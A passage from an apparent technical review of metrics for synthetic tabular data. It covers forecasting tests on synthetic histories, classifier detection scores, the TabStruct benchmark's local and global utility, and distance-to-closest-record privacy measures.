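The framework of Gupta and colleagues does not test patterns over time. A bank that wants to forecast can test synthetic histories more directly by training a forecaster on them and trying it on real ones. Kwon and colleagues use a version in which the model receives a history up to a given date and predicts a value in the record for that date. They train it on synthetic records from the earlier part of the period and test it on real records from the later part, so it cannot learn from the future.

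For numerical predictions they report R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. On Rossmann, a forecaster trained on ClavaDDPM's output scored 0.58, level with the best generator. Forecasters trained on the output of REaLTabFormer and SDV's multi-table generator scored 0.29 and −65, respectively. On sales data from Walmart, scores ranged from about 0 to 0.52.

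ClavaDDPM's result is surprising because its dates looked random. One likely reason is that Kwon and colleagues sort the rows, align the dates and remove duplicates before calculating all but the timestamp scores. A user who skipped those repairs might get worse results. Kwon and colleagues also give no result for a forecaster trained on real histories, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to the synthetic data rather than the difficulty of the task.

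Across four datasets, generators' rankings on changes within histories agreed better with their forecasting results than their rankings on ordinary fidelity did, with average rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.40. On Rossmann, ordinary fidelity agreed better (0.93 against 0.69). With only seven or eight generators per dataset, these results modestly support the idea that measures of change over time are better predictors of usefulness.

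Berka's transactions come at irregular intervals, which rules out this forecasting test. Kwon and colleagues instead used whole histories to predict whether a client lived in Moravia, and even a model trained on real data did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.502. One generator's output gave 0.557, but the higher score isn't evidence of good synthetic data when the real data is so close to chance.

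### One client, many rows

A client's transaction history can also identify them when no single transaction would. Many clients make withdrawals of a common amount, but a particular sequence of them may belong to only one client. Suppose every transaction falls into one of 50 equally common kinds, independently of the others. In a table of a million transactions, about 20,000 match any given kind. There are 6.25 million possible sequences of four transactions, so most would not appear in the table at all.

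The usual privacy measure, distance to closest record (DCR), compares single rows, so it doesn't depend on whether the nearest matches of a synthetic client's 50 rows belong to 50 different people or to one. If a generator copied one client's whole history and changed every amount slightly, each row could be as far from its nearest real row as an ordinary synthetic row is, but someone who knew the client's habits could still recognise the history.

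Kwon and colleagues measured this difference on Berka. They rounded the values into categories and counted how many runs of three consecutive rows in each synthetic history also occurred in the real data.

| Generator | Median DCR | Single rows found in real data | Three-row runs found in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | 47 | 99.9% | 11% |
| REaLTabFormer | 49 | 99.4% | 72% |

REaLTabFormer looks very slightly safer when judged by distance, but the comparison of runs shows that it reproduces far more of the real histories. It also generates more realistic dates, so its advantage in fidelity may come partly from copying.

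But the shared runs are not proof of copying, since many clients receive a salary, pay rent and then pay a bank fee. A comparison with holdout clients is missing. If close to 72% of their three-row runs also occurred in the training data, REaLTabFormer's figure would not suggest copying. Kwon and colleagues attribute its high overlap to generating rows one after another, but it had the highest overlap on only three of their seven main datasets, and its overlap on a set of Freddie Mac mortgages was 0.3%.

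Row distances can also exaggerate the privacy risk. When Kwon and colleagues matched Berka rows only with rows from the same date, ClavaDDPM's median distance rose from 47 to 5,761, because most of the close matches had been between transactions on different dates.

To protect clients, an evaluator therefore has to treat the client as the unit throughout. A holdout set should consist of whole clients. If some of a client's rows go into training and the rest into the holdout, a generator that has memorized the client will produce rows close to both, and the comparison will hide the overfitting. Membership inference, which researchers have tried on ClavaDDPM trained on Berka, likewise has to test whether a client was in the training data, not just whether a particular transaction was. If a differential privacy guarantee limits the effect of one row on the probability of any output to a factor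 of e^ε, a client with 200 rows could change that probability by a factor of up to e^(200ε).

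## The detection test: can a classifier tell real rows from synthetic ones?

The detection score, or classifier two-sample test (C2ST), compares whole rows, whereas the shape and trend scores compare one or two columns at a time. An evaluator mixes real and synthetic rows, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on rows it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, the two tables are alike in every respect this classifier can detect. *XGenBoost* describes the classifier as compressing each row to a single number, roughly how synthetic it looks, so the test only has to compare those numbers.

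The test still classifies each row separately. In the bank example with shuffled dates, no classifier could detect that a balance doesn't follow from the previous one, because the previous balance is in another row.

### From AUC to score

SDV's *Detection* page sets out the SDMetrics version. The software stacks the two tables and adds a column recording whether each row is real or synthetic. It splits the result into training and validation rows, trains a classifier to predict the extra column, and calculates the AUC on the validation rows. It repeats this with several splits and converts the average AUC:

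score = 1 − (2 × max(AUC, 0.5) − 1)

An AUC of 0.5 gives a score of 1, an AUC of 0.75 gives 0.5, and an AUC of 1 gives 0. A high score means the synthetic rows are hard to detect.

Unlike SDMetrics, *XGenBoost* and synthyverse, a Python library for evaluating synthetic tables, report the AUC itself, so lower is better. A reported score of 0.6 therefore means an AUC of 0.6 in these two sources but corresponds to an AUC of 0.7 in SDMetrics.

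Papers sometimes describe their own scoring convention incorrectly. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) states that a low C2ST score indicates good synthetic data. Yet in its results TabSyn, which has the best shape and trend scores on Default, gets a C2ST score of 98.27 out of 100. If that were the classifier's accuracy, the classifier would have told real rows from synthetic ones almost every time. A follow-up paper, *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same TabDDPM results and marks the C2ST column as higher-is-better, which matches the SDMetrics convention.

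The classifier must also be tested on rows it wasn't trained on. synthyverse trains it on the first rows of the synthetic table and tests it on the last ones. Adult has 28,943 training rows and 16,281 test rows, so the synthetic table needs 45,224 rows to keep the two groups from overlapping. If a user supplies only 28,943, every synthetic test row is also a training row, and the table looks easier to detect than it is.

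### What logistic regression misses

SDMetrics offers two classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector classifier. Logistic regression gives each numerical column and each category a weight, adds up the weighted values, and turns the sum into a probability.

The exclusive-or table shows the limits of using logistic regression as the detector. Each column is half "yes" in both the real and the synthetic version, so logistic regression gives no column any weight and assigns every row the same probability. The AUC is therefore 0.5, and the synthetic table gets a perfect score of 1.

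An ideal classifier would label every rule-breaking row synthetic. If we compare a random synthetic row with a random real row, half the time the synthetic row breaks the rule and ranks as more suspicious. The other half of the time, both rows obey the rule and tie, which counts as half a success. The AUC is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and the score is 0.5.

The problem extends well beyond exclusive-or. If all numerical averages and category shares match between the two tables, logistic regression's best weights are all zero, so it cannot tell the tables apart, whatever else differs. A real table whose columns have been shuffled separately would therefore score about 1, even though it has lost every relationship between columns. The test can also miss faults within a single column. If everyone in the real table earns 50, while half the people in the synthetic table earn 0 and half earn 100,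 the shape score is 0.5, but logistic regression cannot tell the tables apart.

The test can miss blanks in numerical columns in the same way. SDMetrics fills them with the column's mean, so blanks that occur at random barely change the average.

Decision trees can combine columns, because they split the rows on one column and then split each group on another. XGBoost builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) compared XGBoost with logistic regression and random forests on 11 datasets and six generators, with five synthetic tables for each combination. Tuned XGBoost was consistently the best at telling real rows from synthetic ones. On a table of nursery-school applications, it classified about 70% of rows correctly when the synthetic ones came from CTGAN, compared with 50% for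 guessing.

Results for TabSyn on Adult suggest how much the choice can matter. Fang and colleagues measured a detection score of 98.68, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.51. Kapar and colleagues trained XGBoost on ten TabSyn versions of Adult and found that it relied on largely the same faults in all ten. The two teams prepared the data differently, so their results are not directly comparable, but a score near 100 clearly did not rule out detectable faults.

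A good detection score can come from good synthetic data or from a poor classifier. SDV labels its measure as beta and warns that the result depends heavily on the algorithm. Tuning the classifier helps. *XGenBoost* tries 32 combinations of settings and chooses between them on separate validation rows. synthyverse can do the same, but it saves the chosen settings in a file and reuses them the next time it tunes the same type of classifier. Unless the user deletes the file, synthyverse tests a second generator's data using settings tuned on the first generator's data.

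### How TabSyn gave itself away

One trivial fault Kapar and colleagues found was that TabSyn sometimes produced fractions for education, which Adult records as a whole number from 1 to 16. If a share f of synthetic rows contains such a fraction and no real row does, a classifier using only this clue has an AUC of (1 + f)/2. If 60% of synthetic rows had fractions, the AUC would be 0.8, and rounding would remove the clue without making the data noticeably more useful. Kapar and colleagues therefore warn that a detector can be too sensitive for some purposes.

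Even XGBoost can miss such clues. Adult also has a survey weight for each person, a whole number usually in the tens or hundreds of thousands. In the examples Fang and colleagues print, all three TabSyn rows have fractional weights. A one-line check for decimals would catch them, but XGBoost's trees can only split values at a threshold, so they would need to separate thousands of individual whole numbers.

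Other faults were more serious. XGBoost gave one synthetic row, a 17-year-old who had left school by eighth grade, only a 3.6% probability of being real. Among real 17-year-olds, 0.7% have that level of education, and people with that level average 49 years old. The correlation between age and education is 0.54 among people aged 20 or younger but only 0.03 across the whole table, so SDMetrics' current trend score would ignore the pair.

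Kapar and colleagues then looked for small changes that would make the classifier classify this row as real. Raising her education to a more usual level worked, as did changing her age to 22 and her working week from 10 hours to 25. All the solutions also changed her survey weight. A developer can learn more from such examples than from the score.

The classifier also helps show whether a generator produces a category at the wrong frequency or combines it with the wrong values in other columns. TabSyn produced too few people in protective services, a rare occupation. It produced about the right number of people with an unknown occupation, but XGBoost still tended to identify them as synthetic, probably because their other characteristics did not fit with an unknown occupation.

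None of this means that an easily detected table is useless. In the follow-up by Fang and colleagues, CTGAN beat TVAE on detection for both Default and Shoppers, a table of 12,330 visits to shopping websites. TVAE beat CTGAN on ML efficacy both times:

| Table | Generator | Detection score | ML efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | CTGAN | 61.89 | 68.68 |
| Default | TVAE | 52.63 | 72.24 |
| Shoppers | CTGAN | 67.18 | 83.22 |
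| Shoppers | TVAE | 21.29 | 86.65 |

### The SMOTE result on Default

The scores conflict more sharply in the first study by Fang and colleagues, who tried to make diffusion generators memorize less by adding SMOTE's interpolated rows to the training data. On the Default dataset, TabDDPM's shape score fell from 97.58 to 94.89, and its ML efficacy barely changed, from 76.79 to 76.92. But its trend score fell from 94.46 to 28.63, and its detection score fell from 91.85 to 72.73.

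| Table | Generator | Trend, without → with SMOTE | Detection, without → with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | TabDDPM | 94.46 → 28.63 | 91.85 → 72.73 |
| Default | TabSyn | 96.82 → 32.70 | 98.27 → 81.38 |
| Shoppers | TabDDPM | 92.92 → 83.09 | 86.74 → 64.05 |
| Shoppers | TabSyn | 97.83 → 94.59 | 95.44 → 79.89 |
| Adult | TabDDPM | 97.78 → 90.76 | 94.63 → 80.75 |
| Adult | TabSyn | 98.19 → 91.74 | 98.68 → 82.55 |

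SMOTE plausibly did some real damage because, as Fang and colleagues note, it does not suit categorical columns. A point between category 1 and category 2 belongs to neither. But the trend collapse on Default looks mostly like an error in how the software handled the columns.

The size of the collapse is the first clue. Fourteen of Default's 24 columns are numerical, so 91 of its 276 pairs (33%) involve only numbers. If those pairs all scored 100 and every pair with a categorical column scored 0, the trend score would be 33.0. TabSyn got 32.70, and STaSy, another diffusion generator, got 32.54. (Fang and colleagues count one more categorical column, which would make the figure 30.3.)

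Such low scores for the categorical pairs are hard to reconcile with the high shape scores. If the category labels had become unrecognisable, the ten categorical columns would also have scored 0 individually, and the shape score could not have exceeded 58. But if the labels were intact, many pairs could not have scored close to 0. For example, about 60% of the clients are women, and well over 90% of clients fall in the lowest of ten equal-width bins for a given monthly payment, because a few payments are very large. In any table with those shares, at least half the rows must be women in the lowest bin, so the pair must score at least 0.5.

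The shape and trend calculations therefore probably read the categories differently, possibly because of number formats. If software writes a category as 2 in one table and 2.0 in the other, the two match as numbers but not as text. Default uses number codes for all its categories, so a program could easily convert the whole table to decimals. Adult and Shoppers include categories written as words, which would prevent that.

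Fang and colleagues' other results are also evidence against real damage this large. They trained a neural network to spot implausible rows. On Default, it flagged 28% of the rows from SMOTE and 39% of those from TabCutMix, their own method of swapping values between people with the same outcome, yet TabDDPM's trend score with TabCutMix was still 93.27. The SMOTE figure does suggest a problem specific to Default, because the network flagged less than 1% of SMOTE's rows on Adult and Shoppers.

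The drop in detection needs a different explanation, since it occurred on all three tables and ranged from 14 to 23 points. One possible explanation is that SMOTE changed the share of people with each outcome, since analysts normally use it to add rows to the rarer class. If it raised the share of defaulters from 22% to 50%, and the generator learned that share, the outcome column alone would give logistic regression an AUC of 0.64 and a detection score of 72. ML efficacy would hardly fall, because it is an AUC, which depends only on ranking. The synthetic table would in fact differ from the real one, but an analyst who knew the true share could correct this by reweighting the rows.

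### Copies pass the test

A generator that returns each training row once gets a perfect detection score. When SDMetrics mixes the copy with the original, every row appears twice, once labelled real and once labelled synthetic. A classifier flexible enough to memorize individual rows will do worse than chance, because if it was trained on a row labelled synthetic, it will label the identical real row synthetic too. An AUC well below 0.5 would be a useful warning of copying, but the formula raises it to 0.5, which gives a score of 1.

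Kapar and colleagues suggest training the classifier on real rows that the generator never saw, so that the result also reflects how well the generator generalises. This can expose a generator that repeats a few training rows many times, because copies of the same rows will appear in both the classifier's training data and its test data. It does not expose a generator that copies each row once, because the generator's training rows and the holdout rows come from the same population, and a classifier has no general way to tell them apart when it has not seen those particular rows before.

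However, an attacker can use a similar classifier to find out who was in the training data. synthyverse's *ClassifierMIA* trains one, by default a random forest, to separate synthetic rows from reference rows that the generator did not train on. The attacker then applies it to particular people's records and treats those that look most synthetic as likely members of the training data. If the generator copied its training rows, it gets a perfect detection score, but the people in those rows are fully exposed because the forest was trained on their exact records, labelled synthetic.

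A very low detection score also doesn't mean that the synthetic data protects people's privacy. If the synthetic table were a copy of Adult with 0.1 added to every education level, XGBoost could identify every synthetic row, and the detection score would fall to 0. But anyone who knew a person in the table could still find their record.

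## The TabStruct benchmark: predicting one column or all of them

ML efficacy measures the usefulness of synthetic data by how well a predictor trained on it does on real rows, so only faults that affect the predictions lower the score. A predictor trained on the copy of Adult with slightly raised education levels would do almost as well as one trained on the original, even if the copy is easy to detect.

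### What goes into an ML efficacy score

The evaluator has to choose which column to predict, which predictor to use, how carefully to tune it, and what to compare the result with. Any of these choices can change which generator ranks first.

The effect of the predictor is clear in Du and Li (2025), *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms*. One of their generators, PrivSyn, adjusts a synthetic table until its frequencies for small groups of columns match the real ones. On one dataset it ranked third when the predictor was linear regression and fifth when it was a decision tree. Du and Li therefore tune eight predictors and average the relative loss:

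loss = average of (score_real − score_synthetic) / score_real

Here score_real is a predictor's score on real test rows after training on real rows, and score_synthetic is its score on the same test rows after training on synthetic rows.

Dividing by the real-data score also makes results easier to compare across tables. TabSyn's AUCs of 0.915 on Adult and 0.764 on Default are 98.7% and 99.2% of those achieved by training on real rows. But a ratio can make a bad generator look better than it is. CoDi's AUC on Default is 68% of the real-data figure, even though it did little better than guessing.

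### Thirteen generators on 29 datasets

*TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2026) is a larger benchmark from the team whose earlier one included a verbatim copy of the training data. It tests 13 generators on 23 real-world datasets and six simulated ones. The simulated rows come from published causal models that experts have checked, so the true relationships between the columns are known. The team chose real-world datasets on which generators do not already get near-perfect scores.

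TabStruct split each dataset ten times, tuned each generator on the generator's own training objective, and had each one produce as many rows as it was trained on. Its predictor combines nine models, most of them tuned. The paper calls ML efficacy "local utility" because it concerns only one column. It also reports two privacy measures and four measures of how well the synthetic and real distributions match: shape, trend, alpha-precision and beta-recall.

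Alpha-precision asks whether the synthetic rows are as typical of the real data as real rows are. Beta-recall asks whether the synthetic rows cover the real data's variety. Alaa and colleagues, who introduced both in 2022, define them through regions. Let S_α be the smallest region that contains a share α of the real population, so that S_0.1 holds the most typical tenth. If P_α is the share of synthetic rows that fall in S_α, a perfect generator has P_α = α for every α. The score is

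alpha-precision = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ |P_α − α| dα

Beta-recall swaps the two tables. It takes the smallest region that contains a share β of the synthetic distribution, finds the share R_β of real rows inside it, and applies the same formula:

beta-recall = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ |R_β − β| dβ

If a generator produces only the more typical half of the population, in the right proportions, half of its rows fall in the region that should hold a quarter, and all of them fall in the region that should hold half. The integral is 1/4, so alpha-precision is 0.5. Beta-recall is also 0.5, because the region holding all the synthetic rows contains only half of the real ones. A generator that repeats the single most typical row scores 0 on both.

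These measures compare whole rows, so in principle they can detect faults that no pair of columns reveals. In the exclusive-or table, half of the synthetic rows contain combinations of answers that never occur in the real table, and alpha-precision is 0.5. In practice, software has to estimate the regions from a limited number of rows. Du and Li describe a synthetic row as covered if it lies within a set distance of a real one, so the results depend on that distance. If it is large enough to allow one changed answer, every row in the exclusive-or table counts as covered.

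### Two balls and eight independence statements

Jiang and colleagues object that none of these measures directly checks whether a synthetic table keeps the structure of the real data, meaning which columns depend on each other and which are conditionally independent given others. Two columns are conditionally independent given a third if, among rows with the same value in the third, knowing the value in one doesn't help you predict the value in the other.

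The example in TabStruct is a table of measurements on two balls, A and B, made of the same material. The columns are the density, the two volumes, the two masses, the distance between the balls, the gravitational pull between them, and the Earth's pull on A. Denser balls tend to be heavier, so density and the Earth's pull on A are related. But the Earth's pull depends only on A's mass, so among balls with the same mass, density gives no further information about the pull.

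The physics implies eight such statements. Four of them involve the pull between the balls, which is the column to be predicted.

| Once this is known | These should be unrelated | SMOTE | TVAE | CTGAN | TabDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both masses | Pull between balls, density | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both masses | Pull between balls, volume of A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both masses | Pull between balls, volume of B | yes | no | yes | yes |
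| Both masses | Pull between balls, Earth's pull on A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mass of A | Density, Earth's pull on A | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mass of A | Volume of A, Earth's pull on A | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mass of A | Mass of B, Earth's pull on A | no | yes | no | yes |
| Density | Mass of A, mass of B | no | yes | no | yes |

SMOTE preserves all four statements about the predicted column but violates the other four. It has the highest local utility of the four generators, 0.94. TabDiff, a diffusion model, preserves seven of the eight statements but has a lower local utility of 0.83.

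Some of SMOTE's failures are puzzling. The Earth's pull is proportional to mass, and if two rows obey a proportional law, so does every point on the line between them. If the data had no noise, A's mass would still determine the Earth's pull exactly after interpolation, and density would add no information. The violations therefore probably come from noise in the data or the sensitivity of the test.

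Each of the six simulated datasets has 72,000 training rows, and the software tests every statement at the 1% significance level. A remaining correlation of about 0.01 between numerical columns is therefore enough to make an independence statement fail, even if it would hardly matter to a user. The list also includes statements that two columns *should* be related, so a generator cannot score well just by drawing every column independently.

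### Global utility

Nobody has a full list of true independence statements for a real table such as Adult, so Jiang and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no causal model. They predict each column from all the others and average the results.

utility of a categorical column = accuracy_synthetic / accuracy_real

utility of a numerical column = error_real / error_synthetic

global utility = average utility over all columns, including the usual target

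The subscripts show which rows the predictor was trained on, and it is always tested on real rows. Accuracy is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category, and error is the root mean square error. A value of 1 means the synthetic rows were as good for training as the real ones.

In the exclusive-or table, training on synthetic rows halves the accuracy of predicting each column, so global utility is 0.5, while the old trend score was 100%.

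The idea has some theoretical appeal. In a causal model, the columns that help predict a given column are its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. A generator that preserves these relationships should allow good predictions of every column. But good predictions don't prove that the generator preserved them, because a predictor can also do well by using columns that merely stand in for the real causes.

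### Where the scores disagree

Jiang and colleagues report these average results on the real-world datasets. A higher DCR (distance to closest record) means synthetic rows are further from training rows.

| Table | Trend | Beta-recall | DCR | Local utility | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| SMOTE | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
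| TabDiff | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| TabSyn | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| TVAE | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| CTGAN | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| TabDDPM | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

SMOTE had the best local utility on 28 of the 29 datasets but only middling global utility. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to SMOTE interpolating between rows of the same class, which favours the target column. They suggest that diffusion models have high global utility because their training resembles the test, in that the network reconstructs every column at each step using the others.

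On the six simulated datasets, global utility tracked structure better than local utility did. Jiang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the share of independence and dependence statements that a synthetic table satisfied. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.84 for global utility, 0.49 for beta-recall, 0.47 each for shape and trend, and 0.14 for local utility. Local utility correlated well (0.78) with the share satisfied when only statements involving the target were counted.

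On the simulated datasets, CTGAN nearly tied with TabDiff for second place on local utility but ranked last of the 13 generators on structure.

Jiang and colleagues fitted causal models to the synthetic tables and used them to predict the effect of changing one variable. The mean squared error was 0.09 with TabSyn's data and 0.87 with CTGAN's. Generators with higher global utility tended to have lower error (rank correlation −0.90), but the relationship with local utility was much weaker (−0.21). Someone who chooses a generator for causal work by its ML efficacy could therefore get one whose data give poor predictions of these effects.

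### How far to trust global utility

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between global utility and structure in experiments and did not prove it. The link also held on five larger simulated datasets, with 109 to 724 columns, where the rank correlation was 0.81. When they added hidden causes to three of the simulated datasets, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.76. All of this evidence comes from simulated data, because the link can only be checked where the true structure is known.

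Jiang and colleagues trained GReaT, the generator based on a language model, with the columns ordered so that causes came before effects, and changed nothing else. On a simulated healthcare table, global utility rose from 0.19 to 0.43. Results varied a lot between runs, but the average improved on all six datasets.

The term "causal structure" also overstates what the test measures. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are unrelated once B is known. The same is true if C causes B and B causes A. So a generator can satisfy every statement on the list even if the direction of some of the arrows can't be determined from the table.

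The ratios also make global utility depend heavily on columns that are almost determined by the others. Suppose a numerical column has a standard deviation of 100, and a predictor trained on real rows has an error of 1. If training on synthetic rows gives an error of 5, the column's utility is only 0.2, although the predictor still explains 99.75% of the variation. But an unpredictable column has a utility of about 1 for any generator that gets its average right. When Jiang and colleagues used the unadjusted accuracies and errors instead, the rank correlation with structure fell from 0.84 to 0.57, so the result depends a good deal on using ratios.

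Weighting every column equally is another choice. In the Default dataset, the six monthly bill columns together count six times as much as the column recording whether the client defaulted. In Adult, the survey weight counts as much as income.

Jiang and colleagues rescale the scores on each dataset so that the worst result becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, then average them across datasets. On Ada, an economics table with 4,562 rows, TabDDPM's original local utility was 0.88. The lowest on that table was 0.86 and the highest 1.01, so its rescaled score is 0.13. TabDDPM's average of 0.27 therefore does not mean that predictors lost 73% of their accuracy. Adding or removing one very bad generator would also change other generators' scores.

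Many of the differences in structure scores are small. On Hailfinder, a simulated weather dataset, the training rows satisfied 98% of the statements and TabSyn's rows satisfied 71%. Eight of the 13 generators scored between 47% and 53%, and several of them varied at least that much between runs. The benchmark separates the diffusion models from the rest more convincingly than it ranks the weaker generators.

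The detailed results also appear to contain an error. GReaT and GOGGLE, a generator that tries to learn a graph of the columns, have identical figures on every measure for Hailfinder, Ada and two other datasets. Two methods this different would not match to two decimals by chance. The match casts doubt on the figures for at least one of them but does not affect the comparison between SMOTE and the diffusion models.

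### TabDDPM's missing target

TabDDPM had the strangest results in the benchmark. It ranked in the top three on global utility for 26 of the 29 datasets, but never on local utility. The global average includes the target column, and the datasets have nothing in common that would make their targets unusually hard. A generator that handles columns so well overall should have handled the target well for at least a few datasets.

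Other studies do not show this weakness. Du and Li found that TabDDPM had the lowest prediction loss of six generators on 10 of 12 datasets. Kotelnikov and colleagues, who created TabDDPM, found that it did slightly better than SMOTE on the Adult dataset.

Differences in tuning may explain part of the conflict. Du and Li chose each generator's settings partly by how well predictors performed on its output, which improved TabDDPM's prediction results by about 14% over its default settings. Jiang and colleagues chose settings by each generator's own training objective, which gives no special weight to the target. The two teams also used different datasets and software versions.

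But tuning alone is unlikely to hurt only the target so consistently. For classification, TabDDPM treats the target separately from the other columns and generates rows to suit a given class. Du and Li credit this for its good predictions. If the benchmark's software handled that step badly, only the target would suffer. This is a guess, but if it is right, the most striking disagreement in the benchmark comes partly from the implementation. The contrast for SMOTE and CTGAN doesn't depend on this guess.

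### One task, many tasks and other rankings

ML efficacy may be the better measure for a user with one fixed task. If a bank wants synthetic rows only to train a model that predicts default, it gains nothing from rows that also help predict May's bill from June's. Jiang and colleagues recommend SMOTE as a baseline when prediction is the main aim and privacy matters less. Global utility makes more sense for a table such as a synthetic census, whose publisher cannot know which columns researchers will study. But both scores measure only prediction, and a researcher estimating an effect also needs valid confidence intervals.

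Global utility has the practical advantage of depending less on the choice of predictors. CTGAN ranked second on local utility with nine predictors but tenth with three untuned ones, while the global ranking of all 13 generators stayed the same. An unlucky match between a predictor and a column matters less when the score averages over many columns. However, comparing global utility requires synthetic tables of equal size. SMOTE's global utility on the simulated datasets was 0.39 when it produced as many rows as it was trained on, and 0.13 when it produced a fifth as many.

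Disagreement between measures is not peculiar to TabStruct. Du and Li measured fidelity by the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of "work" needed to turn one distribution into another, averaged over single columns and pairs. They also tested how accurately each table answers counting questions about three columns at a time, such as how many people fall within a given range of ages and hours and have a given occupation. These are their results for Adult, where lower is better throughout:

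| Generator | Distance from real data | Error on counts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.020 | 0.006 | 1.4% |
| PrivSyn | 0.024 | 0.009 | 12.0% |
| GReaT | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.9% |
| CTGAN | 0.059 | 0.015 | 3.9% |

PrivSyn's distance is nearly as small as the 0.020 between two random halves of the real data. PrivSyn is better than CTGAN for counting people but worse for predicting their incomes. GReaT is better than both for predicting incomes but well behind on the other two measures. TabDDPM does well on all three, so the measures don't always conflict, but the ranks of two of the four generators would depend on the use.

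Rankings also conflicted in the studies of linked tables and histories by Gupta and colleagues and by Kwon and colleagues. Together, these results support choosing measures by intended use rather than replacing ML efficacy with global utility as a single overall score.

### The best score belongs to the training data

None of these quality measures penalises copying. In TabStruct, the training data scored 1.00 on shape, trend, alpha-precision and beta-recall, and 0.00 on both privacy measures. A verbatim copy also has a global utility of 1, because the numerator and denominator are the same.

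SMOTE had a beta-recall of 0.77 on the real-world data, while no other generator exceeded 0.30. Because SMOTE interpolates between real rows, almost every real person has a synthetic row nearby. Its high score may largely reflect closeness to the people in the training data rather than good coverage of the population.

Closeness to the training data did not guarantee high global utility, however. SMOTE scored 0.41, while TabSyn and TabDiff both scored 0.73 with rows much further from the training data. This is some evidence that a generator can preserve many relationships without producing near-copies. But on the simulated datasets, the rank correlation between DCR and structure was −0.43, so tables further from the training rows tended to preserve less structure. DCR here is also a median, so it is a poor guide to the risk for the most exposed individuals.

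In another test, on three simulated datasets, Jiang and colleagues set aside a sample of real rows and scored it as if it were synthetic. SMOTE beat this sample on the trend score but had a much lower DCR, so they concluded that SMOTE overfits. They suggest judging a generator's DCR against that of such a sample instead of trying to maximize it.

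## Distance to the closest record, tested against membership inference

The DCR figures in TabStruct belong to the most common family of privacy indicators for synthetic tables. For a synthetic row s, the distance to closest record is

DCR(s) = min dist(s, t), over all training rows t

A low value means that some real person has a very similar row. Evaluators choose the distance themselves. Many add the differences in the numerical columns to the number of categorical columns that disagree. A simpler version puts the numbers into bins and counts the columns in which two rows differ, as in this example with four synthetic rows:

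| Synthetic row | Distance to nearest training row | Distance to second nearest training row | Distance to nearest holdout row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The average DCR is 1.5. Identical match share (IMS) is the percentage of synthetic rows that match a training row in every column. Only row 1 does, so the IMS is 25%.

The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides the distance to the nearest training row by the distance to the second nearest. Row 3 has a ratio of 0.75, because two people are about equally close to it. Row 4 has a ratio of 0.2, because it resembles one person far more than anyone else.

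The DCR share is the percentage of synthetic rows that are nearer to a training row than to a holdout row, with ties counting as half. Rows 1 and 4 are nearer to a training row and row 2 is tied, so the share is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. A generator that learned only the population's distribution would score about 50% if the two sets were the same size. With Adult's 28,943 training rows and 16,281 test rows, it would score 64%, because 64% of the real rows are training rows. *CoRTeC* (2026), which presents a way to release tables with a formal privacy guarantee, avoids this problem by using a random subset of Adult's training rows equal in size to the test set.

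Companies often turn distances into a pass/fail test. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe the usual version. The evaluator measures how far each synthetic row is from its nearest training row, then does the same for each holdout row. The table passes if

5th percentile of synthetic distances ≥ 5th percentile of holdout distances

The NNDR test works the same way. A table passes the IMS test if it has no more exact matches with the training rows than the holdout has.

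Other versions exist, so "DCR" may refer to different calculations in different papers. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) counts the synthetic rows whose distance to the closest real row is below a low percentile of the distances between real rows, then divides by the expected number. Other versions measure the distance from each real row to the synthetic table and compare the results for training rows and holdout rows.

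### The case for measuring distance

Distances take little computation and require no retraining or knowledge of how the generator works. Platzer and Reutterer (2021) proposed the DCR share partly for this reason in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*. Platzer works for MOSTLY AI, which makes one of the generators they tested.

Platzer and Reutterer argue that a short distance means nothing by itself, because a good synthetic table should contain about as many coincidental matches as a real one. Deleting the exact matches would leak information, because a combination missing from a large enough synthetic table would point to a real record. They consider any resemblance to real people coincidental if the synthetic rows are no closer to the training rows than to real rows left out of training.

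They split each of four public tables in half, trained seven generators on one half, and used the other as the holdout. For comparison, they also took real rows and replaced some of the values with values from other people's rows. Some of their results were:

| Source of the 50,000 rows | DCR share, Adult | DCR share, Default | Average DCR, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 50.4% | 50.1% | 4.49 |
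| MOSTLY AI | 50.6% | 51.1% | 2.34 |
| synthpop | 58.0% | 59.7% | 2.14 |
| Real rows, 10% of values replaced | 94.3% | 99.4% | 0.84 |
| Real rows, 50% of values replaced | 59.2% | 90.1% | 3.24 |
| Real rows, 90% of values replaced | 49.8% | 50.8% | 3.84 |

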